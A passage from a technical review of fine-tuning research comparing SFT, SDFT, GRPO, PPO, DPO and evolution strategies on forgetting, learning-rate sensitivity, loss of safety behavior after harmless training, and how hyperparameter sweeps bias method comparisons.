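In their main experiment, Joshi and colleagues compared the two methods on chemistry (2,674 training examples), tool use (4,046) and the bar exam (1,501). They measured retention as the average score across nine abilities, including coding, mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and two kinds of safety behavior.

The grid for Qwen2.5-7B covered seven learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, always with two epochs and three seeds. SFT had 21 combinations, and SDFT had 42 because its grid also included two values of α. The grid for Qwen2.5-14B was similar. The chemistry and bar exam results come from different questions than those used to choose the settings, but the tool-use test was too small to split. The table gives the runs with the highest gain minus loss, in points.

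| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| 7B, tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| 7B, bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| 14B, chemistry | 26.5 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| 14B, tool use | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 14B, bar exam | 19.9 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |

On chemistry, SDFT learns more and also forgets more. On tool use, the two methods perform about the same. The bar exam is the only task where SDFT is better on both measures, and this holds at both model sizes. The size of its lead depends on how much forgetting is allowed. On the 7-billion-weight model, SDFT gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3 when forgetting was limited to 3 points, but the gains were 8.6 and 7.3 when the limit was 2 points. SDFT's advantage on the bar exam survived a separate search for each method, so it is probably real,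 at least for this kind of task. Many of the bar exam test questions are rewordings of training questions, so the gains partly reflect memorization.

SDFT also needs tuning for retention. On the bar exam, choosing its settings by new-task score alone added 0.1 points of new-task gain and 3.1 points of forgetting. For SFT on chemistry, the same choice added 2.2 points of gain and 7.1 points of forgetting. SDFT tolerates a wider range of learning rates before forgetting becomes severe, which helps anyone who can't run a sweep. But each SDFT run takes about 1.9 times as much computation as an SFT run, because the model writes answers during training.

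The tuned SFT model for chemistry lost 1.4 points on average, but its instruction following fell by 9.0 points while its coding rose by 5.8. SDFT's instruction following fell further, by 15.6 points. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. The models may have kept much of their knowledge but become less likely to answer in a suitable form. Joshi and colleagues suggest asking the same questions in both formats to test this.

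Testing nine abilities after every run takes a lot of work, so they looked for ways to tune with fewer tests or fewer runs. They used the chemistry task to choose three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests), which led to the same settings as all nine on the other two tasks. They also tried starting at the smallest batch size and repeatedly halving the range of learning rates, moving lower whenever the loss exceeded 2 points. This search needed only 4 combinations of batch size and learning rate per task instead of 21. It found the same SFT settings as the full sweep for chemistry and tool use, but its settings for the bar exam were 2.7 points worse.

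### How a high learning rate could cause forgetting

Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates cause more forgetting even at the same training loss, and they also propose a mechanism. They measured the average angle between the main directions of a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. At equal training loss, these directions had rotated farther in models trained at higher rates. Most of this difference arose early in training.

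To see why, they examined points along individual updates. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but each further increase in length reduced the loss by less. A long step therefore rotates the model more for each unit of improvement than a short one.

The one-weight parabola gives a simple version of this argument. An update moves the weight by ηλ times its distance from the minimum and removes a fraction ηλ(2 − ηλ) of the loss. The movement per fraction of loss removed is

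1/(2 − ηλ)

which is 0.53 when ηλ is 0.1 and 2 when ηλ is 1.5. The longer step moves the weight almost four times as far for the same proportional improvement. Extending this to a whole run assumes that the rotations from successive steps add up and do not mostly cancel.

One rerun by Joshi and colleagues fits this account. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU with a fifth of the original learning rate but eight times as many updates, so the learning rates summed over all updates came to 1.6 times the original total. This run lost nothing, while the original lost 33 points. Step size seems to matter more here than the total amount of training, although the summed learning rate is only an upper limit on how far the weights move.

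The curvature λ also matters, because at higher curvature the same learning rate acts like a longer step. Rofin and colleagues use this to explain catastrophic overtraining, a pattern Springer and colleagues described in 2025, in which a model that has had more pretraining can be better before fine-tuning and worse after it. Pretraining usually ends with a falling learning rate, and a lower rate lets the model settle in regions of higher curvature. Fine-tuning such a model at the usual rate then does more damage.

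Rofin and colleagues reproduced part of this in a network with 100 simple features, some useful only for pretraining, some only for fine-tuning and some for both. The network fit the new data with either large or small steps, but large steps erased more of the features useful only for pretraining. The mechanism can therefore produce forgetting, but we can't tell from such a simple network how much of the forgetting in language models it explains.

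*RL's Razor* found that changes in an image classifier's activations explained only about half of the variation in forgetting, far less than the KL divergence did. However, that experiment compared different training methods, whereas Rofin and colleagues varied the learning rate within one method. Joshi and colleagues looked for early warning signs in the size of the weight changes and the loss on the new task, but neither differed noticeably between runs with severe forgetting and runs without it. For now, checking for forgetting requires testing the old abilities.

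### When a lower rate prevents learning

Lowering the learning rate does not always solve forgetting. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*, Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to label each word's part of speech, using 16 to 256 examples. With SFT on 64 examples, the model learned the task quickly, but its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell to zero. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ made learning worse and still caused substantial forgetting. At 10⁻⁴, the model avoided severe forgetting but did not learn the task. They concluded that a lower learning rate was not an effective remedy.

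This is weaker evidence than the sweeps by Joshi and colleagues, because Bohnet and colleagues tried only three learning rates, showed a single run for each and deliberately did not select the best model. A useful rate could lie in the fivefold gap between the two lowest, and they acknowledge that their last result might hint at settings that allow learning without forgetting. Their lowest rate had a very different effect in the sweeps by Joshi and colleagues, where it was the highest rate tried and the Qwen models forgot severely.

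Still, small datasets may leave less room for tuning. With 16 examples and a batch size of 8, one epoch has only two updates, so a low learning rate needs many epochs to have any effect. Low rates seem to have limits with more data too. Joshi and colleagues found that on chemistry, a third epoch at a low rate added little, and the gains still fell short of those from two epochs at a higher rate. Rofin and colleagues found some loss of general ability at every learning rate they tested.

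### Loss of safety behavior after harmless training

Chat models' training to refuse harmful requests can weaken after fine-tuning on harmless data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the share of harmful requests that a model answered unsafely, as judged by another language model. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised this share from near zero to 85.7% in the worst case. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The collapse in safety occurred across several model families and ways of choosing the examples.

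The models could still recognize harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found that the internal signal for refusal remained, but a stronger signal for compliance outweighed it in the last layers. A few safety examples restored the refusals. This resembles ordinary forgetting, where a model's written answers degrade more than its underlying knowledge.

Whether such losses can be avoided again depends partly on the training settings. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers usually run these experiments once, with fixed settings, and have generally not explored the effect of the learning rate or the optimizer. The effect of longer training is uncertain, since one study found slightly less harmful output after five epochs than after one, while another found that harmful output tended to rise with more training. Judge models can also rate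 the same answer differently.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim et al., 2025) treats the loss of safety behavior as an optimization problem. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, the paper suggests that overly aggressive training settings play a large part in that loss. *DataRx* (2026), which compares two learning rates on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, gives a reason to doubt that gentle settings are enough. Mistral started with the weakest safety behavior and lost much of it even at the lower rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The higher rate generally gave better accuracy on the new tasks, so developers who tune for accuracy alone would tend to choose the more damaging setting. *DataRx* also suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used low learning rates and models with stronger safety training.

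These findings are compatible if a lower learning rate reduces forgetting by an amount that depends on the model. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on grade-school mathematics at learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁵, with and without LoRA. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, which extends the pattern in *RL's Razor* to safety. Larger models lost less, although model size made no difference to the trade-off in the chemistry experiments in *RL's Razor*.

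The learning rate also affects comparisons between methods meant to protect safety during fine-tuning. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two such methods, SafeInstr and BEA, worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates and that harmful output rose quickly outside it. The paper's own method worked over a wider range, but a comparison at a single rate outside the range where the other two work would exaggerate its lead.

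The tuned models of Joshi and colleagues give some idea of how much forgetting remains after a proper search. They tuned both SFT and SDFT on three harmless tasks at two model sizes, for 12 combinations in total. In all 12, scores fell by 3.6 to 17.7 points for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and by 1.7 to 12.0 points for refusing harmful requests. On-policy training did not consistently protect safety. SDFT lost more jailbreak resistance than SFT on chemistry and tool use at both sizes, and less on the bar exam. Only two of the nine abilities in the average that guided the search concerned safety, so giving safety more weight might lead to settings that preserve more of it.

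## Reinforcement learning with GRPO and its competitors

GRPO was the main on-policy method compared with SFT in the forgetting experiments, which often ran it at only one learning rate. Its competitors include PPO and DAPO, which are closely related to it, and evolution strategies, which train a model without computing gradients. Claims that one of these methods beats another are harder to check than claims about SFT, because each run takes more compute and chance affects the result more.

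### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) trains on questions whose answers a program can score. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, gives the usual formula for this comparison, called the advantage:

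advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training raises the probability of the whole correct answer, including any poor steps in its reasoning, and lowers the probability of the other three. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the reward part of the update.

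GRPO also discourages large changes. For each token, it computes the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. It then maximizes the smaller of

ρ × advantage and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token in the correct answer has no further influence once its probability has risen by 20%. Many versions also subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting model.

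Clipping doesn't replace a good learning rate. At the first update on a new batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the step can be as large as the learning rate allows. After a step that goes too far, clipping removes the gradient that would push the model farther but doesn't pull it back. Lian notes that the method therefore cannot strictly limit how far the model moves.

### Why sweeps are rarer and harder to read

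In SFT, every run in a sweep trains on the same example answers, and the loss on held-out text gives a fairly precise comparison. A GRPO run has a much noisier signal. With four sampled answers per group, a model that solves a question a quarter of the time will get all four wrong in 32% of groups and learn nothing from them.

The training data also change during the run because the model writes them, so two runs at different learning rates soon train on different answers. Once the model solves a question 90% of the time, about 66% of groups of four answers have identical rewards, so the training signal weakens as the model improves. A high learning rate can also damage the model so badly that nearly all its answers fail, which leaves few successes to help it recover.

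Generating the answers takes a lot of compute. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) scored about 3 million answers in each run on a simple arithmetic task. Researchers therefore tend to test few learning rates and repeat few runs, although the results are noisy enough to need more of both.

### A web agent that GRPO did not improve

In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether GRPO could improve a model already trained with SFT to use web pages. They used Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights on MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks such as clicking menus and filling in forms. The model read each page as text and earned a reward of 1 only if it completed the task. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the four-answer example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

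The main experiment had 18 runs that varied the learning rate, the KL penalty, the seed, the starting model and the clipping range. Gan and colleagues tested every model on the same 55 episodes, with five starting conditions for each of 11 tasks. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. The SFT model solved 27 episodes, or 49.1%. The table shows the results of GRPO runs that started from that model without a KL penalty.

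| Learning rate | Success | Change from SFT in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.7% | +3.6 (0 to +10.9) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 49.1% | 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33.3% | −15.0 (−20.9 to −9.5) |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | −49.1 (−62.7 to −36.4) |

The gain at the lowest rate amounts to two episodes. One run at this rate still scored 5.1 points higher than SFT in a larger test of 275 episodes, so Gan and colleagues trained the same configuration with six seeds. Success ranged from 45.5% to 52.7% and averaged 49.7%, almost exactly the SFT score. The small gain was probably due to the seed. The losses at the two higher rates are much larger than this variation and come from results pooled over three and two seeds.

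Gan and colleagues' claim that the learning rate is the only setting that affects success holds only without a KL penalty. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, success fell to zero without the penalty, but a penalty of 0.05 restored the SFT model's result on each of the 55 episodes. The schedule also mattered, since runs with warmup and cosine decay at peak rates of 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ got worse and then recovered. These changes prevented damage, but none produced a clear improvement.

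The damaged models mostly failed by producing invalid commands, in 63% of episodes at the middle rate and 98% at the high one. The size of the weight change did not predict the damage. The weights moved slightly less in the runs that collapsed than in those that lost 15 points, and they moved most in the run where the KL penalty kept the model at its SFT score. At the middle rate, restoring either the original attention weights or the original feed-forward weights was enough to repair the model, but restoring any single group of weights did not repair the collapsed model.

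### Why the null result is informative

A failure to improve could mean that the training program was faulty or the learning rate too low. Gan and colleagues tested this by running the same program on ten other MiniWoB tasks, chosen because the SFT model solved them more often with random sampling than with greedy decoding. The SFT model solved 20% of the episodes, and the best of six GRPO runs solved 42%. Five of the six runs improved by 12 to 22 points, including both runs at 3 × 10⁻⁶. That rate is therefore high enough to change the model's behavior when there is something to learn from the task.

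The average gain over all six runs was 13 points, which is smaller than the best run's gain. The choice of tasks may also have helped, because greedy decoding did unusually badly on them and almost any change to the model might have raised the score somewhat. Still, a program that could not learn would be unlikely to improve the score in five runs out of six.

Gan and colleagues conclude that GRPO helps only when sampling beats greedy decoding. On the original 11 tasks, greedy decoding succeeded 49% of the time and sampling 32% to 38%. The explanation is plausible because GRPO trains on sampled answers, and comparing the two success rates before a long run takes little compute. But two sets of tasks are too few to establish a general rule. GRPO could also have made the sampled answers more reliable on the original tasks without changing the greedy score.

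The null result is stronger evidence against a large gain on these tasks than against a small one. With 275 episodes per model, four of the five best configurations were within 5 points of SFT, but a true gain of 2 or 3 points could have gone unnoticed. When the model saw screenshots instead of text, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ gave the highest score, 70.9% compared with 63.6% for SFT. The best run of the 8-billion-weight model with screenshots led SFT by 9.1 points. Neither lead is statistically clear, but both raise the possibility that the safe range of learning rates found with text doesn't apply elsewhere. The study can't show how GRPO would affect larger models, other model families or longer web tasks.

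### Evolution strategies and their claimed lead

Evolution strategies (ES) search for better weights by trial and error. Qiu and colleagues make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to all the weights of each one. Every copy answers the training questions, and the program converts its average reward into a score Z, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean of the copies. The update is

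new weights = old weights + α × average of (Z × noise)

so the model moves toward the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt. Here α is the learning rate, but it is on a different scale from GRPO's. With 30 copies and Qiu and colleagues' value of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a typical weight moves by about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per update. GRPO with Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ moves a weight by at most roughly 10⁻⁵. A fixed-setting comparison would make no sense here.

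The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. All methods scored the same number of answers during training and were tested on 2,000 problems. GRPO used groups of 30 answers in the results below.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
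| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES outscores GRPO on every model, by 15 points on average. Qiu and colleagues regard the comparison as conservative because they used one ES setting throughout but searched for the best PPO and GRPO settings on each model. But that search covered only two learning rates, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and two KL penalties. Lee and colleagues' standard for LoRA baselines was three learning rates. For GRPO, the higher rate was better on four of the seven models, so the best rate could be above 10⁻⁵ or between the two tested. Qiu and colleagues also found that PPO and GRPO made little progress unless these settings were precise, so a grid this coarse could easily miss good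 ones.

A second experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers. ES achieved better trade-offs between reward and KL divergence than GRPO, and its reward varied much less between seeds. The experiment tested GRPO at four learning rates, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and its reward was still rising at the highest rate. The experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts, so it is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

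### Two replications

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the original ES program with a different implementation of GRPO. They trained two small models on Countdown and three mathematics benchmarks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by 3 to 4 points. The Countdown results for the two models can be compared with the original ones.

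| Model and method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ES | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 13.0% | 37.6% |

Part of the change on Qwen may come from the prompt. Abdi and colleagues put the questions into the chat format that Qwen expects, which improved its Countdown accuracy but made almost no difference elsewhere. On Llama, ES scored about the same in both studies, so the tests were probably of similar difficulty, yet GRPO's score nearly tripled. This suggests that the original GRPO baseline on that model was far below what GRPO can reach. The cause could be the learning rate, the implementation or the number of updates per batch. Abdi and colleagues reused settings that earlier work had found to be good, without a new sweep, and they don't report GRPO's learning rate.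 They also report each method's peak validation score, which inflates both results.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, ran sweeps for both GRPO and evolution strategies (ES). They trained Qwen3-4B on 200 examples from each of four tasks and chose a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for GRPO and 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ for ES.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
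|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

With 300 updates, ES leads on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The two replications differ on which method is slightly better, but neither supports a typical lead of 15 points. On Countdown, ES led by 28 points with Qwen2.5-3B, the nearest model in the original study, compared with 4 points here, although the newer model is also a better starting point. Each method used one chosen setting for all four tasks, and ES always used a learning rate of half the noise size, so tuning separately for each task could still change the order.

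Some work on ES avoids searching over billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a team that first trained LoRA adapters with SFT, then used ES to adjust only their singular values, and matched GRPO on mathematics in much less time. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares ES with existing models trained by reinforcement learning, measuring the chance that at least one of several answers is correct. This avoids new reinforcement learning runs, but the comparison depends on the learning rates that the developers of those models chose.

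### Random drift in evolution strategies

ES changes the weights far more than GRPO does. Most of the noise has no bearing on the task, and it accumulates as a random walk. Hoy and colleagues show that the total distance is about

α√(dT/N)

where d is the number of weights, T the number of updates and N the number of copies. For 4 billion weights, 30 copies and 100 updates at their learning rate, this gives 87. They measured 87.3 for ES after training on Countdown, compared with 1.0 for GRPO.

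Useful progress grows roughly as αT while the slope of the reward stays constant. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates should therefore give the same progress with about 30% less drift, but take twice the compute. The choice of α and T affects forgetting, which both replications observed. In Abdi and colleagues' experiments, ES had learned most of Countdown after about 200 updates, but accuracy on an older commonsense test kept falling as training continued. Hoy and colleagues trained on the four tasks in sequence and found clear forgetting of earlier tasks with 300 updates per task but not with 100. Even with 100, general knowledge fell by 3.7 points with ES, while it rose by 0.8 with GRPO. Instruction following rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

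### PPO, GRPO and DPO after separate sweeps

PPO, the older method on which GRPO is based, trains a second network to predict the reward, whereas GRPO uses the group mean. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) swept settings separately for PPO, GRPO and DPO. They trained a 7-billion-weight model to give safe answers and a 1-billion-weight model to summarize Reddit posts. Each method had 13 to 18 runs per task, which varied the KL penalty, among other settings. For each sweep, the table gives the highest reward gain that the worst and best runs reached within a fixed range of KL divergence.

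| Task and method | Learning rates | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, GRPO | 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.89 | 2.12 |
| Safety, PPO | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Safety, DPO | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.51 | 1.69 |
| Summaries, GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Summaries, PPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Summaries, DPO | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 0.22 |

On safety, the gains from tuned GRPO and PPO differ by only 0.03, much less than the 0.19 between two GRPO runs with identical listed settings (1.91 and 2.10). Someone who compared GRPO with the worst PPO run would report that GRPO more than doubles the gain. On summaries, GRPO's lead is larger than the spread among GRPO runs with the same settings, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered the two best PPO runs too noisy to use in their main comparison.

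The order reverses when the measure is the area under the curve of reward against KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues repeated PPO and GRPO with five seeds, and PPO had the larger area with every seed on both tasks, averaging 5.0 to GRPO's 4.1 on safety. Repeating the seeds makes each result more certain but doesn't show which measure matters, and the two can disagree because a run can have a high peak and still do worse over the rest of the range.

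DPO's deficit is less certain than it looks in the table. On safety, its best run used both the lowest learning rate and the lowest β in the grid, so even lower values might have done better. The two settings also interact strongly. At β = 0.01, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ cut the gain from 1.69 to 0.52, while at β = 0.1 it made almost no difference. PPO and GRPO also have an advantage over DPO because they train on the same reward model that produces the final score.

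All three methods remained well below the theoretical limit of 2.76 on safety. Choosing the best of up to 10,000 sampled answers reached 2.72, but takes far too much computation for normal use. GRPO's gain varied by only 0.23 across its sweep, so further tuning within the same range is unlikely to close the remaining gap of 0.65.

### DAPO and the effect of test settings

DAPO modifies GRPO by letting probabilities rise farther before clipping, dropping the KL penalty, and giving every token equal weight so that long answers count for more. It also uses dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

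Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with PPO, GRPO and DAPO, then tested the trained models on other benchmarks. The study varied the group size from 2 to 8 for GRPO and DAPO, and the KL penalty for GRPO, but varied the learning rate only for PPO. A higher learning rate made PPO learn faster and reach higher accuracy, with larger fluctuations.

| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
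|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

PPO and GRPO differ by at most 1.1 points. DAPO's largest lead over GRPO is 2.5 points on GSM8K, where a single score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, not counting variation between training runs. The comparison included no repeated seeds and no learning-rate search for GRPO or DAPO, so this lead is weak evidence for DAPO. Dynamic sampling lowered accuracy and used over 25% more computation per step, though this evidence also comes from a single small model.

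Test settings can change scores much more than the choice of method did here. When Lian raised the answer limit for MobileLLM-R1-950M from 2,500 to 16,000 tokens, its MATH-500 score rose from 52.2% to 73.4% with no further training. A method that teaches a model to write longer answers could therefore rank lower under a short limit than under a long one. DAPO produced longer answers than GRPO, so which of the two scores higher may depend on the limit, which was 2,048 tokens in Lian's comparison.

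The seed can matter as much as the test settings. On the ten tasks where GRPO helped the web agent, two runs by Gan and colleagues with different seeds and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ ended at 14% and 38%. Judged by the first seed alone, 10⁻⁵ would have looked harmful and much worse than 5 × 10⁻⁶, but with only the second seed, the two rates would have been 4 points apart.

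## What counts as proper tuning

Poorly tuned baselines misled researchers long before LoRA existed. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested three language-model designs: the LSTM (from 1997), the newer recurrent highway network, and NAS, which was found by an automated search. For each design, a tuning program searched over the learning rate and at least five other settings. The table compares the tuned results with earlier published ones for models of similar size (24 to 28 million weights). The scores are perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small text collection, and lower is better.

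| Design | Published earlier | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. The highway network improved least, probably because its developers had already tuned it more thoroughly than others had tuned the LSTM.

Reusing settings tuned for another dataset also made results worse. On Wikitext-2, which is about twice as large as Penn Treebank, an LSTM scored 76.3 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2 (lower is better). The tuned NAS design scored 69.8 and the tuned highway network 75.6, so the LSTM would have come last with the reused settings. On a third dataset, the LSTM and the highway network almost tied.

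Tuning only the learning rate can also mislead. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) reexamined studies in which Adam did worse than momentum, a form of gradient descent that keeps moving in the direction of earlier steps. Adam's step is ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate, m is the average gradient, v is the average squared gradient, and ε is a constant that most programs set to about 10⁻⁸. If ε is much larger than √v, this is close to (η/ε)m, which is a momentum step with learning rate η/ε. Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum when both η and ε are tuned thoroughly.

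Choi and colleagues first tuned only the starting learning rate on an image classifier and reproduced an earlier result in which Adam did worse. When they also tuned ε and the momentum setting, all four optimizers they tested reached nearly the same error. On two other tasks, the ranking reversed and Adam came first. The best ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks.

The same reasoning gives a simple check for fine-tuning papers. LoRA+ becomes plain LoRA when both matrices have the same learning rate, so if the search includes equal rates, LoRA+ can do worse than plain LoRA only by chance. If a general method clearly does worse than its special case, the search missed good settings.

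### Range and spacing of the sweep

The audit of 64 LoRA papers counted three learning rates as enough. Lee and colleagues tried twelve on Gemma-3-1B at batch size 64, so their results can be used to test that standard. The table shows what they would have found with only three.

| Learning rates included | LoRA's best | PiSSA's best | PiSSA's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻³ | 17.5% | 20.7% | +3.1 |
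| 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 19.7% | 20.6% | +0.9 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8% | 19.5% | −0.3 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, 6.3 × 10⁻⁴, 6.3 × 10⁻³ | 20.5% | 19.1% | −1.4 |
| All twelve | 20.5% | 20.7% | +0.2 |

Each of these small sweeps covers a 100-fold range of learning rates and would have passed the audit, yet their results range from a clear win for PiSSA to a clear loss. When the rates are ten times apart, a sweep can include one method's best rate but leave the other method 3 points below its peak. When the sweep uses every second rate, so that neighboring rates are about 3.2 times apart, PiSSA leads by 0.2 or 0.8 points, depending on where the sweep starts. That spacing avoids the large false gaps but is too wide to settle a difference of half a point.

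The sweep should also include rates on both sides of the best one that give worse results. If a method does best at the edge of its sweep, its true best score may be higher. A wider sweep could only increase the method's lead if it had already won, but might change the ranking if it had lost, as with the six LoRA variants that did best at the highest rate He and colleagues tested. Choi and colleagues checked in every experiment whether the best values were at the edge of the sweep.

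Each method can be tuned over a different range. Choi and colleagues point out that settings with the same name can need different values in different optimizers, so they chose a separate range for each optimizer after a first round of runs. Full fine-tuning and LoRA need different ranges for the same reason.

### Equal runs, equal compute and extra settings

Methods given the same number of runs can use different amounts of compute. RandLoRA took almost three times as long as plain LoRA in He and colleagues' speed test, so twelve RandLoRA runs would use as much compute as 34 LoRA runs. *DeepOBS* (2019), a set of benchmark tasks for optimizers, recommends giving every method the same amount of compute, particularly when some have more settings than others.

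Tuning a method with extra settings gives more chances to find a good combination, as it did for SimPO in its developers' comparison with DPO. But extra settings can make a small search less effective. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) compared tuning only Adam's learning rate with tuning all its settings. On classification tasks, tuning only the learning rate gave better average results for budgets of up to 16 runs. With more runs, the full search did better on some tasks. Across all nine of the paper's tasks, and at every budget, tuning only the learning rate was the option most likely to give the best result.

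Choi and colleagues instead advise tuning all of Adam's settings when a team can do tens of runs. The two studies probably disagree because Choi and colleagues chose search ranges for each task, while Teja S and colleagues used the same ranges for every task. Good ranges reduce the number of runs needed to tune extra settings, but that number doesn't include the work of finding the ranges.

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) doubt that any simple rule can make comparisons between methods fair, because years of experience have already narrowed the search for popular methods. They do think we can safely infer that a method that wins with a smaller tuning budget than its rival would also have won with a larger one. When the winner had the larger budget, the extra tuning may explain the win.

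### How luck inflates the best score

Even a fair search overstates the score it finds. Suppose k settings are equally good and each measured score has the same standard error. The highest score then exceeds the true one by

cₖ × standard error

on average, where cₖ is the expected largest of k random numbers from a standard normal distribution. For three settings, c is 0.85, so a standard error of 0.3 points inflates the best score by about 0.25 points. For twelve settings, c is 1.63 and the best score is about 0.5 points too high. A new method with twelve equally good settings would therefore lead an equally good baseline with three by about a quarter of a point.

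This calculation assumes normally distributed errors with equal spread, which fits the results of at least one careful test. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained eight configurations of an image classifier, ranging from the best to the worst, 128 times each. The scores were close to normally distributed for all but the worst configuration, and the scores of the better configurations all varied by about the same amount.

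In a real sweep, only settings near the peak can score highest by luck, so luck rarely adds the full half point to the best result from twelve learning rates. After about 1,500 runs, Melis and colleagues found that their best scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of repeated runs at the same settings. Picking the best score from four equally good settings would give about the same excess.

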